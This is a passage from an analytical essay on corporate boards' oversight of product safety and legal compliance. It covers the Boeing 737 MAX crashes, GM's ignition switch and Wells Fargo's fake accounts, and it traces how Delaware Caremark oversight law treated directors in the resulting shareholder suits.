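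On 12 November, the Wall Street Journal reported that Boeing had not told airlines or pilots about MCAS. The next day, Arthur Collins, a director, forwarded a news summary to Muilenburg and said he assumed Muilenburg would brief the board. David Calhoun, the lead director (the outside director who speaks for the others when the chief executive is also chairman), advised Muilenburg to do so. Muilenburg sent the directors a memo that day, saying that claims that Boeing had withheld information were "categorically false" and blaming the Lion Air crew. Kenneth Duberstein, a former lead director, wrote to him that the press coverage was terrible and that Boeing should respond more aggressively to concerns about the aircraft. On 18 November, Muilenburg wrote to the board again to complain about media speculation.

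The board first convened by telephone on 23 November, 25 days after the crash and the day after Thanksgiving. The directors' lawyers correctly describe the call as a special meeting devoted entirely to Lion Air, but Muilenburg had told the directors that it was optional. No minutes exist, but management's talking points cover how MCAS worked, the role of false sensor data, and a planned software change to limit the aircraft's response to such data. They also include the acting FAA head's view that the aircraft was safe. The stockholders' lawyer argued that nobody could show Muilenburg had read the points out. If he did, the directors knew by late November roughly how MCAS worked and that Boeing was changing it.

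At the board's next regular meeting, on 16 and 17 December, the agenda allowed five minutes for eight "watch items", including delays in 737 MAX deliveries, and another five for the legal memo. The minutes suggest that the directors' main concern about the aircraft was restoring profitability and efficiency. The Audit Committee received a chart of confirmed complaints that showed safety, health and environmental cases alongside sexual harassment and misuse of company time.

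On 16 January 2019, Muilenburg gave the Lion Air crash one paragraph in his monthly summary and called the software change a possible improvement. In February's summary he did not mention the crash, but reported that Boeing's stock had reached a record high. On 20 February, the general counsel, Michael Luttig, listed Lion Air among significant legal matters for the Audit Committee.

On 25 February, the directors recorded a decision to delay any internal investigation until regulators had finished theirs or the board considered one appropriate. The Ethiopian Airlines aircraft crashed 13 days later.

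### A warning the directors had

Before the Lion Air crash, Boeing's directors received no regular safety reports that could have warned them. After the crash, which killed 189 people, they had a detailed newspaper account of a possible cause, but Muilenburg, the chief executive, denied much of it. The directors did not heed this warning, although Muilenburg's misleading messages made it harder to recognise.

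The directors had some reason to believe him, because some of what he said was true. Lion Air had a poor safety record, and the European Union had banned it from 2007 to 2016. Its mechanic had installed a faulty sensor. The FAA had let the aircraft keep flying, whereas at Theranos the regulator raised the alarm. Most of Boeing's directors were not engineers and could not easily have overruled the FAA and the company's own specialists on a technical question.

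The directors could still have asked questions without overruling anyone, however. Airlines everywhere sometimes have faulty sensors, so blaming the repair did not explain why one bad part could bring down a new airliner. Another obvious question was whether the aircraft should keep carrying passengers until the planned software change was ready. The directors could have hired independent engineers to answer both questions, and asked Luttig whether anyone at Boeing had misled the FAA. By about the time they decided against an investigation, Luttig and Muilenburg both knew of Forkner's text messages, which Boeing gave to the Justice Department that February but not to the FAA until October.

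At Medtronic, a medical device maker, Collins had started every board meeting with product quality and safety, before finance. On 15 March 2019, five days after the second crash, he sent an email recommending that Boeing's board hold a meeting devoted to quality. In the same email he wrote that he did not believe Boeing had a systemic quality problem. His lawyers said this showed that he was suggesting an improvement, not admitting to neglect. That is a fair reading, but the email also shows that a director could know how to oversee safety without the board doing it.

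On 4 April the board created a temporary committee to examine how Boeing designed and built its aircraft. At its meeting on 28 and 29 April, the board spent about two hours and fifteen minutes on the 737 MAX. That August it created a permanent safety committee.

### What Calhoun told the press

After the second crash, Calhoun gave newspaper interviews to present the board as an independent overseer. He said that the board had heard about the Lion Air crash immediately, considered grounding the fleet, and decided that the crash was an anomaly. Zurn accepted the stockholders' allegation that these statements were false. No board agenda or minutes between November and March mentioned grounding.

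Abrams and Shindel reply that the stockholders misquoted Calhoun. According to the transcript they cite, he said "very, very quickly" to describe how soon Muilenburg had briefed the directors, not how soon they had met. The evidence on grounding is weaker for both sides. Nobody took minutes of the November call, so the lack of minutes does not prove that the directors never discussed grounding on it. But the directors have produced no document showing that they did. *Boeing Decision Underscores Need for Board Oversight of “Mission Critical” Product Safety Risks* (2021), by the corporate lawyers Radin and Glasser, advises boards to document their safety oversight, which could have helped settle this dispute.

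The sides also disagree about what the board did on 13 March 2019, the day the FAA grounded the aircraft. The directors' lawyers say the board learned on the evening of 12 March that MCAS might have played a part in the second crash, then met the next morning and recommended grounding. Zurn wrote that the board considered grounding only after the FAA had acted. In both accounts, the board did not decide to ground the aircraft before the second crash.

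Calhoun was still defending Muilenburg that November, saying he had done everything right. The board replaced Muilenburg with Calhoun in December. After taking the job, Calhoun said the directors had never seriously questioned Muilenburg's strategy, partly because business had been so good before the first crash.

### Boeing's defence

Boeing's lawyers argued that the board had overseen the aircraft's safety by following its progress through FAA certification, an extensive review by specialists. They also pointed to internal audits, ethics reporting portals, regular legal updates and directors' visits to factories. Part-time directors have to rely on such systems to some extent, and the FAA had far more engineers than any board committee could employ.

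The FAA also depended on Boeing for information. Boeing gave the agency a safety assessment of MCAS in 2014 and did not update it after making the software more powerful in 2016. A director who was reassured by the certification was therefore relying partly on information from Boeing's managers, much as Mattis had relied on validations that Holmes claimed for her device. Boeing and the FAA both suggested that the certification had complied with the rules. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure replied that the rules needed fixing if a compliant aircraft could crash twice in five months.

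The defence that Boeing had internal safety systems has a different weakness. Those systems may have handled many safety problems well, but the directors could not tell because no one reported the results to them. In effect, the board delegated the safety of its main product and did not check how well it was being handled.

### Would a safety report have revealed the defect?

A quarterly safety report probably would not have prevented the first crash. Boeing had classified MCAS as not safety-critical, and its analysts considered a dangerous failure almost inconceivable. A report on the company's most serious hazards would probably have left MCAS out or called its risk negligible, and it would certainly not have included Forkner's text messages.

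A stricter rule, requiring managers to report every known departure from a certified design, might have worked better. The directors would have learned about the broken warning light in 2017, more than a year before the Lion Air crash. A director might then have asked what else depended on that sensor, and an honest answer would have included MCAS. It is far from certain that a director would have asked this or that the person answering would have been well informed. But managers could not avoid such a rule by deciding that a fault was minor. OpenAI's published commitments contain no comparable rule for its safety committee.

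A safety report to the board would have been far more useful after the first crash. The FAA estimated that, unless MCAS was corrected, it would cause an average of one fatal crash every two to three years in the existing fleet. Boeing reached the same conclusion in its own assessment. According to Zurn, managers did not brief the board on these risks.

A director needs no engineering knowledge to understand that estimate. If the risk was constant, it implies a chance of between about one in nine and one in six of another fatal crash within 132 days. The true chance may have been lower, because the FAA's directive gave pilots new instructions, or higher, because Boeing was adding aircraft to the fleet every month. Either way, directors who saw the estimate in November would have found it hard to treat the Lion Air crash mainly as a problem of publicity and deliveries.

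The directors might still have let the aircraft fly if they had seen the estimate. The FAA had the same estimate and let it fly, expecting the new instructions to protect passengers until Boeing changed the software. Muilenburg later said that Boeing would have grounded the fleet straight after the first accident if it had known then what it knew afterwards. But Boeing had its own risk assessment, and no rule required him to show it to the directors.

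## General Motors and Wells Fargo: facts known inside the company that reached directors late or understated

Boeing's directors received no regular safety reports before the first 737 MAX crash. Directors at General Motors (GM) and the bank Wells Fargo did receive regular risk reports, from officers responsible for preparing them. Yet GM's directors learned years late that a faulty part was killing customers, and Wells Fargo's learned years late that the bank was dismissing more than a thousand employees a year for breaking sales rules. In both companies, this was mostly because people below the board did not pass the facts on. Wells Fargo managers also gave the board a presentation that was false because it left out a figure directors had asked for.

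### GM's ignition switch

GM fitted a weak ignition switch to the Chevrolet Cobalt, the Saturn Ion and other small cars. A knock to the keys could turn the switch from "run" to "accessory" while the car was moving. This shut off the engine, power steering and power brakes, and could stop the airbags from inflating in a crash. GM took more than a decade to recall 2.6 million cars, and in 2014 it linked at least 13 deaths to the switch, according to The Vindicator's *Valukas' GM faulty ignition switch report released*. Insurance Journal's *GM Directors Off the Hook; Court Nixes Investors' Lawsuit Over Ignition Switch* (2015) put the number of deaths blamed on the switch at more than 100.

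After the first recalls in February 2014, GM's board hired Anton Valukas, a former federal prosecutor, to find out why they had taken so long. His law firm interviewed more than 230 witnesses. He set out the findings in his *Report to Board of Directors of General Motors Company* and summarised them for the Senate two months later in *Testimony of Anton R. Valukas* (2014).

A single engineer, Ray DeGiorgio, approved the switch although it was far below GM's specification. By 2004 other engineers knew that the Cobalt could stall on the road, but they did not consider this a safety issue, because they did not realise that turning the key to "accessory" disabled the airbags. GM's committees therefore debated whether a repair was worth its cost. In February 2005 GM told dealers, but not owners, about the stalling, and suggested that customers take unnecessary items off their key rings. The next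 month, engineers showed one committee two "Best Solutions", neither of which improved the switch (Valukas, 2014, *Report to Board of Directors of General Motors Company*).

DeGiorgio approved a stronger switch in 2006 but did not change the part number. Investigators later saw that newer Cobalts had a much better accident record but could not explain why, because they believed the switch was the same. When a safety engineer asked DeGiorgio in 2009 whether the switch had changed, he said there had been no relevant change, according to Fortune (2014). He told Valukas's investigators that he did not remember changing the switch.

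By 2007 GM employees knew that airbags in Cobalts were failing to inflate. A state trooper had already linked the failures to the ignition switch, and his report was in GM's files from that year, but nobody read it, according to MPR News' *Engineer's 'switch from hell' began GM recall woes* (2014). One safety team tried to reproduce drivers' complaints by driving around a company car park, Insurance Journal (2014) reported.

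GM's lawyers were also warned several times. In October 2010 and July 2011, an outside firm told the legal department that GM might have to pay punitive damages (extra damages meant to punish a company) over airbags that failed to inflate. In April 2012, a second firm linked the airbag failures to the switch. A year later, an expert for people suing GM found that the switch had changed in 2006. GM's outside lawyers then concluded that a jury would almost certainly find the switch unreasonably dangerous.

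GM settled that case for $5 million, the most it could pay without the approval of its general counsel, Michael Millikin. He testified that he did not know of the defect until February 2014. *In re General Motors Company Derivative Litigation* (Glasscock, 2015), a Delaware opinion dismissing a stockholders' suit against GM's directors, reports both details. They do not show whether anyone chose the figure to avoid involving Millikin.

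NAFUSA's *Valukas Issues GM Internal Investigation Report* (2014) quotes Valukas as saying that many people at GM dealt with the switch, but that he could not identify anyone with the authority to decide what to do about it. Employees had names for the habits that caused this. In the "GM salute", people crossed their arms and pointed at each other to show that someone else was responsible. In the "GM nod", everyone agreed to a plan with no intention of carrying it out.

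### What GM's directors received

Valukas concluded that the directors first heard about the switch in February 2014. Even then, they treated the first recall as routine at their monthly meeting, according to *GM Board Seen as AWOL on Vehicle Safety Issues*, Deadline Detroit's summary of a New York Times investigation.

Valukas's law firm had worked for GM before, which is some reason for caution about his report. The Center for Auto Safety (2014), an advocacy group, complained that he had omitted evidence that senior managers regarded stalling as a safety defect. If the complaint is right, the engineers' mistake may have been less innocent than he described. But his conclusion that the directors had not known is more secure, since the stockholders who sued them alleged the same.

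The directors did receive information about safety, which their lawyers listed in *Appellees' Answering Brief* (Lafferty, Waesco and colleagues, 2015). In January 2012 the directors read that GM had recalled 11.3 million vehicles worldwide at a cost of $301 million, and that its recall rate was the lowest of any major carmaker. Two months later, the chief risk officer reported on product quality, a category that explicitly included faults that killed or injured customers. He rated the risk "Managed to an Acceptable Level" and entered "None" under the action required from managers or the board.

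The outside lawyers had already warned GM twice about punitive damages. If the chief risk officer did not know this, his assessment was honest but wrong.

The recall rate was also a poor guide, because a low rate can mean either that a company makes good cars or that it is slow to recall bad ones. The directors' lawyers argued that falling warranty claims were a sign of good cars, which is reasonable for many faults. But much of the evidence about this switch was in crash files and lawsuits, and a fatal crash in an old Cobalt might never lead to a warranty claim.

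GM managers could also bring an individual defect to the board, as they did in 2011 with battery problems in the Volt, an electric car. But they reported concerns only "as needed", and nobody handling the Cobalt decided that the board needed to know. Boeing's lawyer described much the same arrangement. The arrangement worked badly at GM because the engineers had decided early on that stalling was not a safety issue, so even a manager who reported every safety issue would not have reported the stalling.

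### Wells Fargo's sales targets

Wells Fargo's branches belonged to its Community Bank division, which Carrie Tolstedt headed from 2007. Wells Fargo's independent directors investigated the division with the law firm Shearman & Sterling and published their findings in the *Sales Practices Investigation Report* (2017).

The Community Bank's leaders wanted each branch to sell more accounts and credit cards every year. They often set targets they expected only half the regions to meet, then ranked branches and staff against those targets. Some senior bankers in Los Angeles and Arizona called their subordinates several times a day to check on sales. Every January the daily targets rose, and staff made lists of friends and relatives who might buy something. Many employees believed they could lose their jobs if they missed their targets.

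Some Wells Fargo employees met their sales goals by opening accounts without customers' permission. They opened as many as 2.1 million, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Wells Fargo sales practices report*. Others changed the phone numbers in customers' records so that the bank's quality surveys would not reach those customers. When the bank caught these employees, it usually dismissed them without asking why so many people were doing the same thing. In September 2016 it agreed to pay $185 million to settle with regulators and the Los Angeles City Attorney, and the Federal Reserve later limited its growth.

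### The missing dismissals

Sales misconduct had appeared in papers for the Wells Fargo board's Audit and Examination Committee since at least 2002. But it was listed among many other items, such as embezzlement and expense fraud, in long quarterly reports whose summaries almost never mentioned it. Managers did not identify it to the board as a major risk until February 2014, after the Los Angeles Times had written about it. A year later they lowered their risk rating from high to medium because they believed the situation was improving.

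In May 2015 the Los Angeles City Attorney sued Wells Fargo. Enrique Hernandez, who chaired the board's Risk Committee, asked for a presentation on the lawsuit and on sales practices generally. John Stumpf, the chief executive, told the staff preparing it that the directors would probably want to know how many employees the bank had dismissed for sales violations. A revised draft said about 1% of employees in the regional bank had been dismissed for such violations in 2013 and 2014.

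Someone deleted that figure during a conference call. Emails suggest that Claudia Russ Anderson, the Community Bank's risk officer, called it unreliable and that Tolstedt supported her, although the head of internal investigations had defended it. None of the participants the lawyers interviewed could remember the discussion, and Tolstedt declined an interview on her lawyer's advice.

| Date | Who had the figure | Employees who lost their jobs over sales violations |
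|---|---|---|
| May 2015 | Internal investigators and some managers | 1,229 in 2013 and 1,293 in 2014 |
| May 2015 | The board's Risk Committee | 230, from one investigation covering 2013 and 2014 |
| May 2016 | The board's Audit and Examination Committee | 1,327 in 2014 and 960 in 2015 |
| September 2016 | The full board | About 5,300 from January 2011 to March 2016 |

The figure of 230 was accurate for the investigation it came from, but that investigation had looked only for the worst offenders. For example, it used a threshold of 50 violations in three months to identify people who changed phone numbers. The directors believed that the problem was mostly in southern California and that 230 was roughly the total. The actual total for those two years was more than ten times as high.

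The Audit and Examination Committee received much better figures in May 2016. They included 1,327 dismissals and resignations for 2014 alone, nearly six times the 230 that the Risk Committee had been told about for a two-year period. The independent directors do not describe anyone on the board noticing the discrepancy before the board learned the figure of 5,300 from a regulator's settlement that September.

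Their report is not a neutral account of the board. Four sitting directors, including Hernandez, oversaw the investigation, as a California State Assembly paper points out. Bloxham (2017), in *Here's How Wells Fargo's Board Of Directors Just Failed Customers*, argued that the report failed to explain the causes of the scandal. A post on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, *One Take on the Report of the Independent Directors of Wells Fargo* (2017), called it only nominally independent. The dismissal figures come from the bank's records, but the description of Hernandez as a persistent critic of Tolstedt relies partly on witnesses' memories.

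### How the facts stopped

At both companies, the people who knew parts of the problem worked in separate departments. GM's database for reporting to its safety regulator did not include the engineers' problem-tracking system or the service bulletins sent to dealers. Wells Fargo's personnel department had records of dismissals, complaints and staff turnover, but no way to combine what they showed about sales. Every department in a company can report its own cases honestly and accurately without the company ever learning the total.

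Wells Fargo's structure made the problem worse. Managers were told to "run it like you own it", and each division had its own risk and personnel staff. The chief risk officer of the whole bank depended for information about the Community Bank on Russ Anderson, who answered mainly to Tolstedt. The chief risk officer had little authority over the division and could only try to persuade Tolstedt to cooperate. Internal investigators had a total for dismissals, but information for the board went through the people whose targets that total called into question.

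Even people who saw many cases tended to treat them separately. A lawyer defending a company against a lawsuit is supposed to concentrate on that lawsuit, and both legal departments did so and missed the pattern. Junior lawyers rarely go over their superiors' heads about a safety problem unless they are almost certain that it exists, according to ACC Docket, a magazine for in-house lawyers. Wells Fargo's auditors missed the pattern too. They checked whether the bank caught employees who broke the rules, and because it was catching many of them, they thought its controls were working. They rated the Community Bank's culture "Strong" in 2013 and 2014.

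Managers can also understate bad news when they summarise it. In July 2012 Michael Bacon, Wells Fargo's head of corporate security, warned senior auditors about a spike in serious sales violations. He also passed on an email in which Russ Anderson complained that Bacon's draft for a board committee made an increase in reports of suspicious activity look much worse than it was. Bacon considered this typical of her. A manager can sincerely believe that a worrying number needs context, but a summary becomes a false report when she removes a number she knows the directors want. The independent directors concluded that Tolstedt and Russ Anderson had kept the dismissal figures from the board, probably because they wanted to deal with the problem in their own way.

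Finally, many employees were afraid to report problems. Some at GM took no notes at important safety meetings because they thought the company's lawyers did not want them to, according to Atlanta Black Star's *General Motors Inquiry Cites Years of Negligence Regarding Fatal Defect*. At Wells Fargo, Tolstedt disliked hearing bad news, and even senior people in her division were often afraid to disagree with her. When employees stay quiet out of fear, a manager who hears no complaints can report that all is well without anyone having lied.

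The clearest apparent case of dishonesty at GM is DeGiorgio's denial that the switch had changed, which delayed the investigation by years. Valukas found no wider cover-up. An honest answer from DeGiorgio would probably have led to an earlier recall, but not necessarily to an earlier report to the board. GM's engineers had decided the stalls were not a safety issue before he changed the switch, and GM took another ten months to recall the Cobalt after learning of the change in 2013.

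### What the directors could have asked for

Directors of a large company cannot follow every operating detail. Lafferty and colleagues made this argument about GM's board, saying that engineers are better placed to handle individual defects and that directors should look mainly at overall figures. They are right about the ignition switch itself, because directors shouldn't be expected to know how hard a car key should be to turn.

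GM's directors could have asked for a quarterly list of lawsuits over deaths and serious injuries in which outside lawyers had warned of punitive damages. Cases involving failed airbags would have been on it by the summer of 2011, more than two years before the recall. A director could then have asked why the same problem kept appearing. The first entries might not have alarmed anyone, since the lawyers described the cause only as a "sensing anomaly". But by August 2012, a second law firm had twice connected the failures to the ignition switch.

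The directors also had reasons to doubt that managers would tell them everything important. In October 2010 the board's Finance and Risk Committee learned from a presentation that, despite some improvement, GM had lacked a consistent way to manage major risks. The following April, internal auditors told the Audit Committee that managers lacked the knowledge or skills to assess risks properly. The warnings were about GM's reporting in general rather than the Cobalt, but they made it unwise to rely on managers to pass on concerns "as needed".

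The objection is much less convincing for Wells Fargo, where the Risk Committee asked for a single total that the bank already had. Hernandez and his colleagues criticised the May 2015 presentation harshly, and managers hired outside consultants to review the bank's sales practices. But the committee could have asked the head of internal investigations directly for the number.

The total alone might not have been enough. Stumpf usually responded to sales misconduct by saying that a few employees were behaving badly and the great majority were not, and a director could have read the deleted 1% figure the same way.

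A better question would have been how many customers used their new accounts. The Community Bank's own tracking showed that the share of new checking and savings accounts that customers funded with more than a trivial amount fell from about 90% in 2005 to below 80% in 2012. Customers sometimes leave an account empty for innocent reasons, but any director could have asked why more than one in five new accounts had almost no money in them.

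## Delaware's duty of oversight and the Boeing lawsuit

Delaware law makes directors liable for poor oversight only if they knew they were neglecting their duty. They don't owe damages for failing to think of a better question, even one that might have uncovered the unauthorised accounts at Wells Fargo. Stockholders can rarely show that directors knew, so courts dismiss most of these lawsuits early. The court let the suit against Boeing's directors proceed, and the parties settled it for $237.5 million.

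### Why Delaware law applies

Boeing, GM, Wells Fargo and Theranos were all Delaware corporations, though none had its headquarters there. American courts generally decide disputes between directors and stockholders under the law of the state where the company is incorporated. For example, a federal judge in California applied Delaware law in 2017 when he allowed a suit against Wells Fargo's directors to proceed. The directors' insurers later paid $240 million to settle it.

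Many of these cases go to Delaware's Court of Chancery, where a chancellor or vice chancellor decides them without a jury. The losing side can appeal to the Delaware Supreme Court.

Oversight cases are usually derivative suits, which stockholders bring on the company's behalf, often against its own directors. Any money they win goes to the company. Because the claim belongs to the company, its board normally decides whether to sue. Stockholders can take over that decision only by showing that the board could not make it impartially, for instance because most directors would probably be liable themselves. They must show this with specific facts in their complaint, before they can question witnesses. Success at this stage shows only that their allegations, if true, could make the directors liable.

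### Caremark and *Stone v. Ritter*

Before 1996, directors of Delaware companies had little legal reason to look for wrongdoing they did not already suspect. In a 1963 case about price-fixing at Allis-Chalmers, an electrical equipment maker, the Delaware Supreme Court held that directors could trust their employees until something made them suspicious.

The modern duty of oversight comes from a case about Caremark International, a healthcare company. Caremark paid about $250 million in penalties and reimbursements after prosecutors accused it of paying doctors to refer patients. Stockholders sued the directors, and the two sides agreed to settle. The directors paid nothing under the settlement, but Chancellor William Allen approved it in 1996 because he thought the claims against them were weak. He also wrote that directors must try in good faith to make sure that important information reaches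 them, including information about whether the company obeys the law. He called a claim that directors had breached this duty "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" to win on, a description Zurn quoted in 2021.

The Delaware Supreme Court adopted Allen's rule in *Stone v. Ritter* (2006). The bank AmSouth had paid $50 million because its employees failed to report suspicious transactions to the federal government. The court held that directors breach the duty if they utterly fail to set up any reporting system or controls, or if they set up a system and then consciously fail to monitor it. AmSouth's directors had a system and had received its reports, so they won even though the system had failed.

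Either breach requires bad faith, meaning the directors knew they were not doing their job. Even gross negligence is not enough. One reason is that Delaware lets companies excuse their directors in advance from paying damages for carelessness, and most large companies do. A company cannot excuse disloyalty, and the court classed a bad-faith failure of oversight as disloyalty.

The two breaches correspond to a missing reporting channel and an ignored warning. The law is much more lenient toward directors when managers give the board false reports or when facts known lower in the company don't reach it. Directors whom managers deceived did not knowingly neglect their duties, and a Delaware statute protects directors who rely in good faith on what officers tell them. Most of the Theranos directors could have used this defence for the years before October 2015.

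### Blue Bell

The lawyers Weinstein, Epstein and Lucas write in *Boeing* that until 2019, courts almost always dismissed oversight claims before trial. That year, in *Marchand v. Barnhill*, the Delaware Supreme Court allowed a suit against the directors of Blue Bell Creameries to proceed.

Blue Bell was a Texas company that made only ice cream. One of the main dangers in making ice cream is listeria, a bacterium that survives freezing and can kill people with weak immune systems. From 2013, tests repeatedly found listeria in the company's plants. Managers received the results, but nothing in the board's minutes suggested that they told the directors.

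In early 2015, health officials traced an outbreak of illness to Blue Bell's ice cream, and three people died. The company recalled all its products, closed all its plants and ran so short of money that it accepted an investment that diluted its stockholders' shares. Even after learning of the contamination and deaths, the directors allegedly left the response entirely to managers and did not require them to report back.

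Jack Marchand, a stockholder, obtained board records and sued. The Court of Chancery dismissed the suit. Blue Bell had sanitation manuals, and government inspectors visited its plants, so in the court's view the company had systems for monitoring food safety, and Marchand's real complaint was that they had not worked.

The Delaware Supreme Court reversed the decision. Chief Justice Leo Strine wrote that the manuals and inspections did not show that the directors had tried to monitor food safety themselves. They had to try because food safety was "essential and mission critical" to a company that sold only ice cream.

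Zurn later listed the six failings that mattered most in the case. The board had no committee responsible for food safety, no schedule for discussing it, and no rule requiring managers to report on it. The minutes showed no regular discussion of it. Managers had received warnings that they apparently did not pass on. They also gave the directors favourable information but held back much less favourable reports.

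The last two failings were the managers' own, but the Supreme Court counted them against the directors as further evidence that the board had no reporting system. Directors who made no effort to receive information therefore cannot defend themselves by saying that managers did not pass it on.

The court did not find the directors liable, and the parties settled for $60 million in 2020. That year Blue Bell also pleaded guilty to shipping contaminated products and agreed to pay $19.35 million to resolve the government's criminal and civil cases.

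A second 2019 decision concerned directors who did have a reporting system. Clovis Oncology, which had one promising cancer drug, published inflated figures for how many patients' tumours had shrunk, because it counted results that no follow-up scan had confirmed. According to the complaint, the directors received reports that showed this but still approved an annual report containing the figures. Weinstein and colleagues recount that the judge described the directors as having "hands on their ears to muffle the alarms".

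### The claim that Boeing's board had no safety system

Two public pension funds, one for New York State employees and one for Colorado firefighters and police, led the suit over the 737 MAX crashes. They argued that nine of the twelve directors in office when the suit began faced a substantial likelihood of liability. In September 2021, Zurn allowed most of their case against the directors to proceed.

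She found the funds' allegations about the period before the first crash "remarkably similar" to Marchand's. Aircraft safety was as central to Boeing as food safety was to Blue Bell, and Boeing's board had likewise lacked a committee responsible for safety, regular discussions of it and required reports on it.

Boeing's lawyers pointed to slides that described safety as an "enduring value" and to reports on the aircraft's progress through certification. Zurn dismissed the slides as slogans, and concluded that the board had followed certification because it affected production and revenue. Certification also did not help the directors because, as the Supreme Court had explained in *Marchand*, a company can comply with safety regulations without its directors monitoring anything, since most of those regulations govern what managers do.

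She also cautioned that the six Blue Bell failings were not a checklist. Directors have wide discretion over how they monitor safety, as long as they make a genuine attempt.

### How Zurn inferred what the directors knew

The funds also had to show that the directors knew they were falling short. In *Marchand*, the Supreme Court inferred this from the lack of any attempt to monitor food safety. Zurn thought Boeing's record supported the same inference, but said she did not need it because the directors' own words were enough.

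Arthur Collins had emailed David Calhoun to suggest a board meeting on quality, recalling Medtronic's practice. Zurn took the email as evidence that the directors knew they should have had a way to receive safety information. She reasoned similarly that if Calhoun falsely claimed in newspaper interviews that the board had evaluated the aircraft's risks after the first crash, he must have known that it should have done so.

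The emails and interviews are weaker evidence than she suggests. All of them date from after the second crash, so they show little about what directors knew before the first. They also came from two directors, and she concluded from the interviews only that "at least Calhoun" had known. Using Collins's email against the board might discourage other directors from suggesting improvements in writing.

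Inferring bad faith from the lack of a system is more persuasive, because it applies to every director who attended years of meetings without asking for a safety report. But it comes close to treating neglect as bad faith, since people sometimes overlook an obvious duty without deciding to.

### Missing minutes

Zurn also counted gaps in Boeing's records against the directors. She inferred that Boeing had produced every document that could help them, so where the minutes did not mention aircraft safety, she accepted the allegation that the directors had not discussed it.

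Radin and Glasser wrote more cautiously in Weil's *Boeing Decision Underscores Need for Board Oversight* (2021) that the decision focused on what the documents showed the board had not done, "or at least did not document doing".

The inference is reasonable early in a case because the company writes and keeps the records. At trial, however, Boeing's directors could have testified about undocumented conversations.

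### The claim that the directors ignored a warning

The pension funds also argued that the Lion Air crash was a red flag the directors ignored. This was awkward to combine with their first argument, because a claim about ignored warnings normally assumes that the board had a reporting system. Harvard University's *The Caremark Rule and Board Level AI Risk Management* describes the two kinds of claim as mutually exclusive.

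Zurn wrote that she did not need to decide whether the funds could make both claims at once, because the claim about the missing system was enough. She also concluded that even if Boeing's Audit Committee and internal audits amounted to a system, as the company argued, the directors had ignored the crash and press reports about MCAS.

In many oversight cases, directors can discover the wrongdoing, such as accounting fraud, only through internal reports, whereas Boeing's directors could learn about MCAS from the Wall Street Journal. They knew of the article but did not challenge Muilenburg's denial, and in February 2019 they formally postponed any investigation. Delaware courts don't usually hold directors liable if they try to deal with a problem and fail, but Zurn did not think these directors had tried.

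### The claims that failed

The funds alleged that the board had bought Muilenburg's silence by letting him retire with unvested stock worth about $38.6 million instead of dismissing him for cause. Zurn found no specific facts to support this, and reasoned that the board could legitimately want to spare Boeing a public fight with its former chief executive.

The claim against Boeing's officers failed on procedural grounds. The funds had shown that the directors could not impartially decide whether to sue themselves, but not that they were unable to decide whether to sue the chief engineer or the general counsel. Zurn therefore never considered whether the officers had done anything wrong.

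### The settlement

The parties signed a settlement in November 2021, two months after the opinion, and the court approved it in early 2022. The directors' insurers paid Boeing $237.5 million, and the directors paid nothing themselves. Boeing also agreed to change how its board oversees safety. The directors did not admit wrongdoing, and no court found them liable.

The settlement recovered about 1% of Boeing's costs, which the company put in 2020 at $20 billion, plus more than $2.5 billion related to litigation. JD Supra speculated that the harsh language in the opinion may have encouraged Boeing to settle, but acknowledged that outsiders could not know. The directors had reason to avoid a trial, because insurance policies often exclude deliberate wrongdoing once a court has established it in a final ruling. The stockholders also had reason to settle, because at trial they would have had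 to prove bad faith, which is much harder than alleging it.

### General Motors: a poor system was enough

GM's stockholders sued its directors over the ignition switch, and Vice Chancellor Sam Glasscock dismissed the suit in June 2015. The Delaware Supreme Court upheld his decision the following year.

The stockholders complained that the directors had not received the information they needed about the defect. But GM's board had a reporting system, which included regular reports on risk, and Glasscock concluded that the stockholders were really asking for a better one. Flaws in a system do not prove that directors made no effort to have one. The directors also could not have ignored warnings about the switch, because none had reached them.

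Glasscock ruled four years before *Marchand*, and a judge today might look harder at what GM's directors did to monitor safety. The result would probably be the same, because GM's chief risk officer reported to the board on product faults that could kill people, while nobody at Blue Bell had to report to its board about listeria.

### SolarWinds: business risk is different

SolarWinds sold software for managing computer networks. In 2020, hackers working for the Russian government hid malicious code in its updates, which as many as 18,000 customers installed. Stockholders sued the directors for failing to oversee cybersecurity, and Glasscock dismissed this suit too, in September 2022.

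Two board committees were responsible for cybersecurity, and one received a briefing on it in February 2019. But the full board apparently did not discuss the subject between the company's stock market listing in October 2018 and the discovery of the attack in December 2020. Glasscock considered this poor oversight, but not bad faith.

He also distinguished breaches of law from business risk. Blue Bell and Boeing had allegedly violated safety rules, but SolarWinds was the victim of a crime, and the stockholders had not identified any law it had broken. Where no law sets a standard, how much a board spends on protection against criminals is a business judgement, which courts are reluctant to second-guess. *In re The Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation* (Zurn, 2026) quotes him as saying that no Delaware case had imposed oversight liability solely for failing to monitor business risk, though he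 could imagine an extreme case that would justify it.

This distinction is reasonable, because every business takes risks and some turn out badly. But it also makes directors' legal exposure depend on how thoroughly the government regulates a danger, which may have little to do with how many people it could kill. If a company's most dangerous activity is barely regulated, its directors may face less risk of liability in an oversight suit than the directors of an ice-cream maker, which has to follow food-safety rules.

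### Boeing's second lawsuit

On 5 January 2024, a panel covering an unused door blew off a 737 MAX at about 15,000 feet. Eight people on the Alaska Airlines flight suffered minor injuries, and the aircraft landed safely. Boeing workers had removed four bolts from the panel while repairing rivets, had not put them back, and had made no record of removing them. Stockholders sued the directors again.

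The same judge, Zurn, heard the case. She had by then joined the Delaware Supreme Court but sat in the Court of Chancery for this suit, which she dismissed in August 2026. The board now discussed aircraft safety at every meeting, and its Aerospace Safety Committee had met at least 23 times between January 2022 and July 2024. The committee met within a day of the accident, whereas in 2018 the board had taken 25 days to hold an optional call.

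The board plainly had a reporting system, so the stockholders argued that the directors had ignored what it showed. Their complaint devoted 95 pages to reports on inexperienced workers, defective parts, debris left in aircraft and other problems, and called nearly all of them red flags. Zurn worried that this approach would punish directors for asking for information, and repeated the defendants' reply that "if everything is a red flag, then nothing is". She wrote that a red flag has to reveal lawbreaking or an approaching disaster and be closely related to the harm that followed.

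One of her examples shows how lenient this standard is. The directors knew that the FAA had sent Boeing letters of investigation, and they could have asked what the letters were about. But the stockholders could not show that the directors knew the subject of the letters, so the letters did not count as a warning about missing records.

In the other example, workers wrongly certified manufacturing steps as complete. Managers reported that the problem had remained steady from 2021 to 2023 and that their efforts had not yet meaningfully reduced it. Zurn did not consider this a red flag either, because managers had investigated the causes, increased training and kept the board informed.

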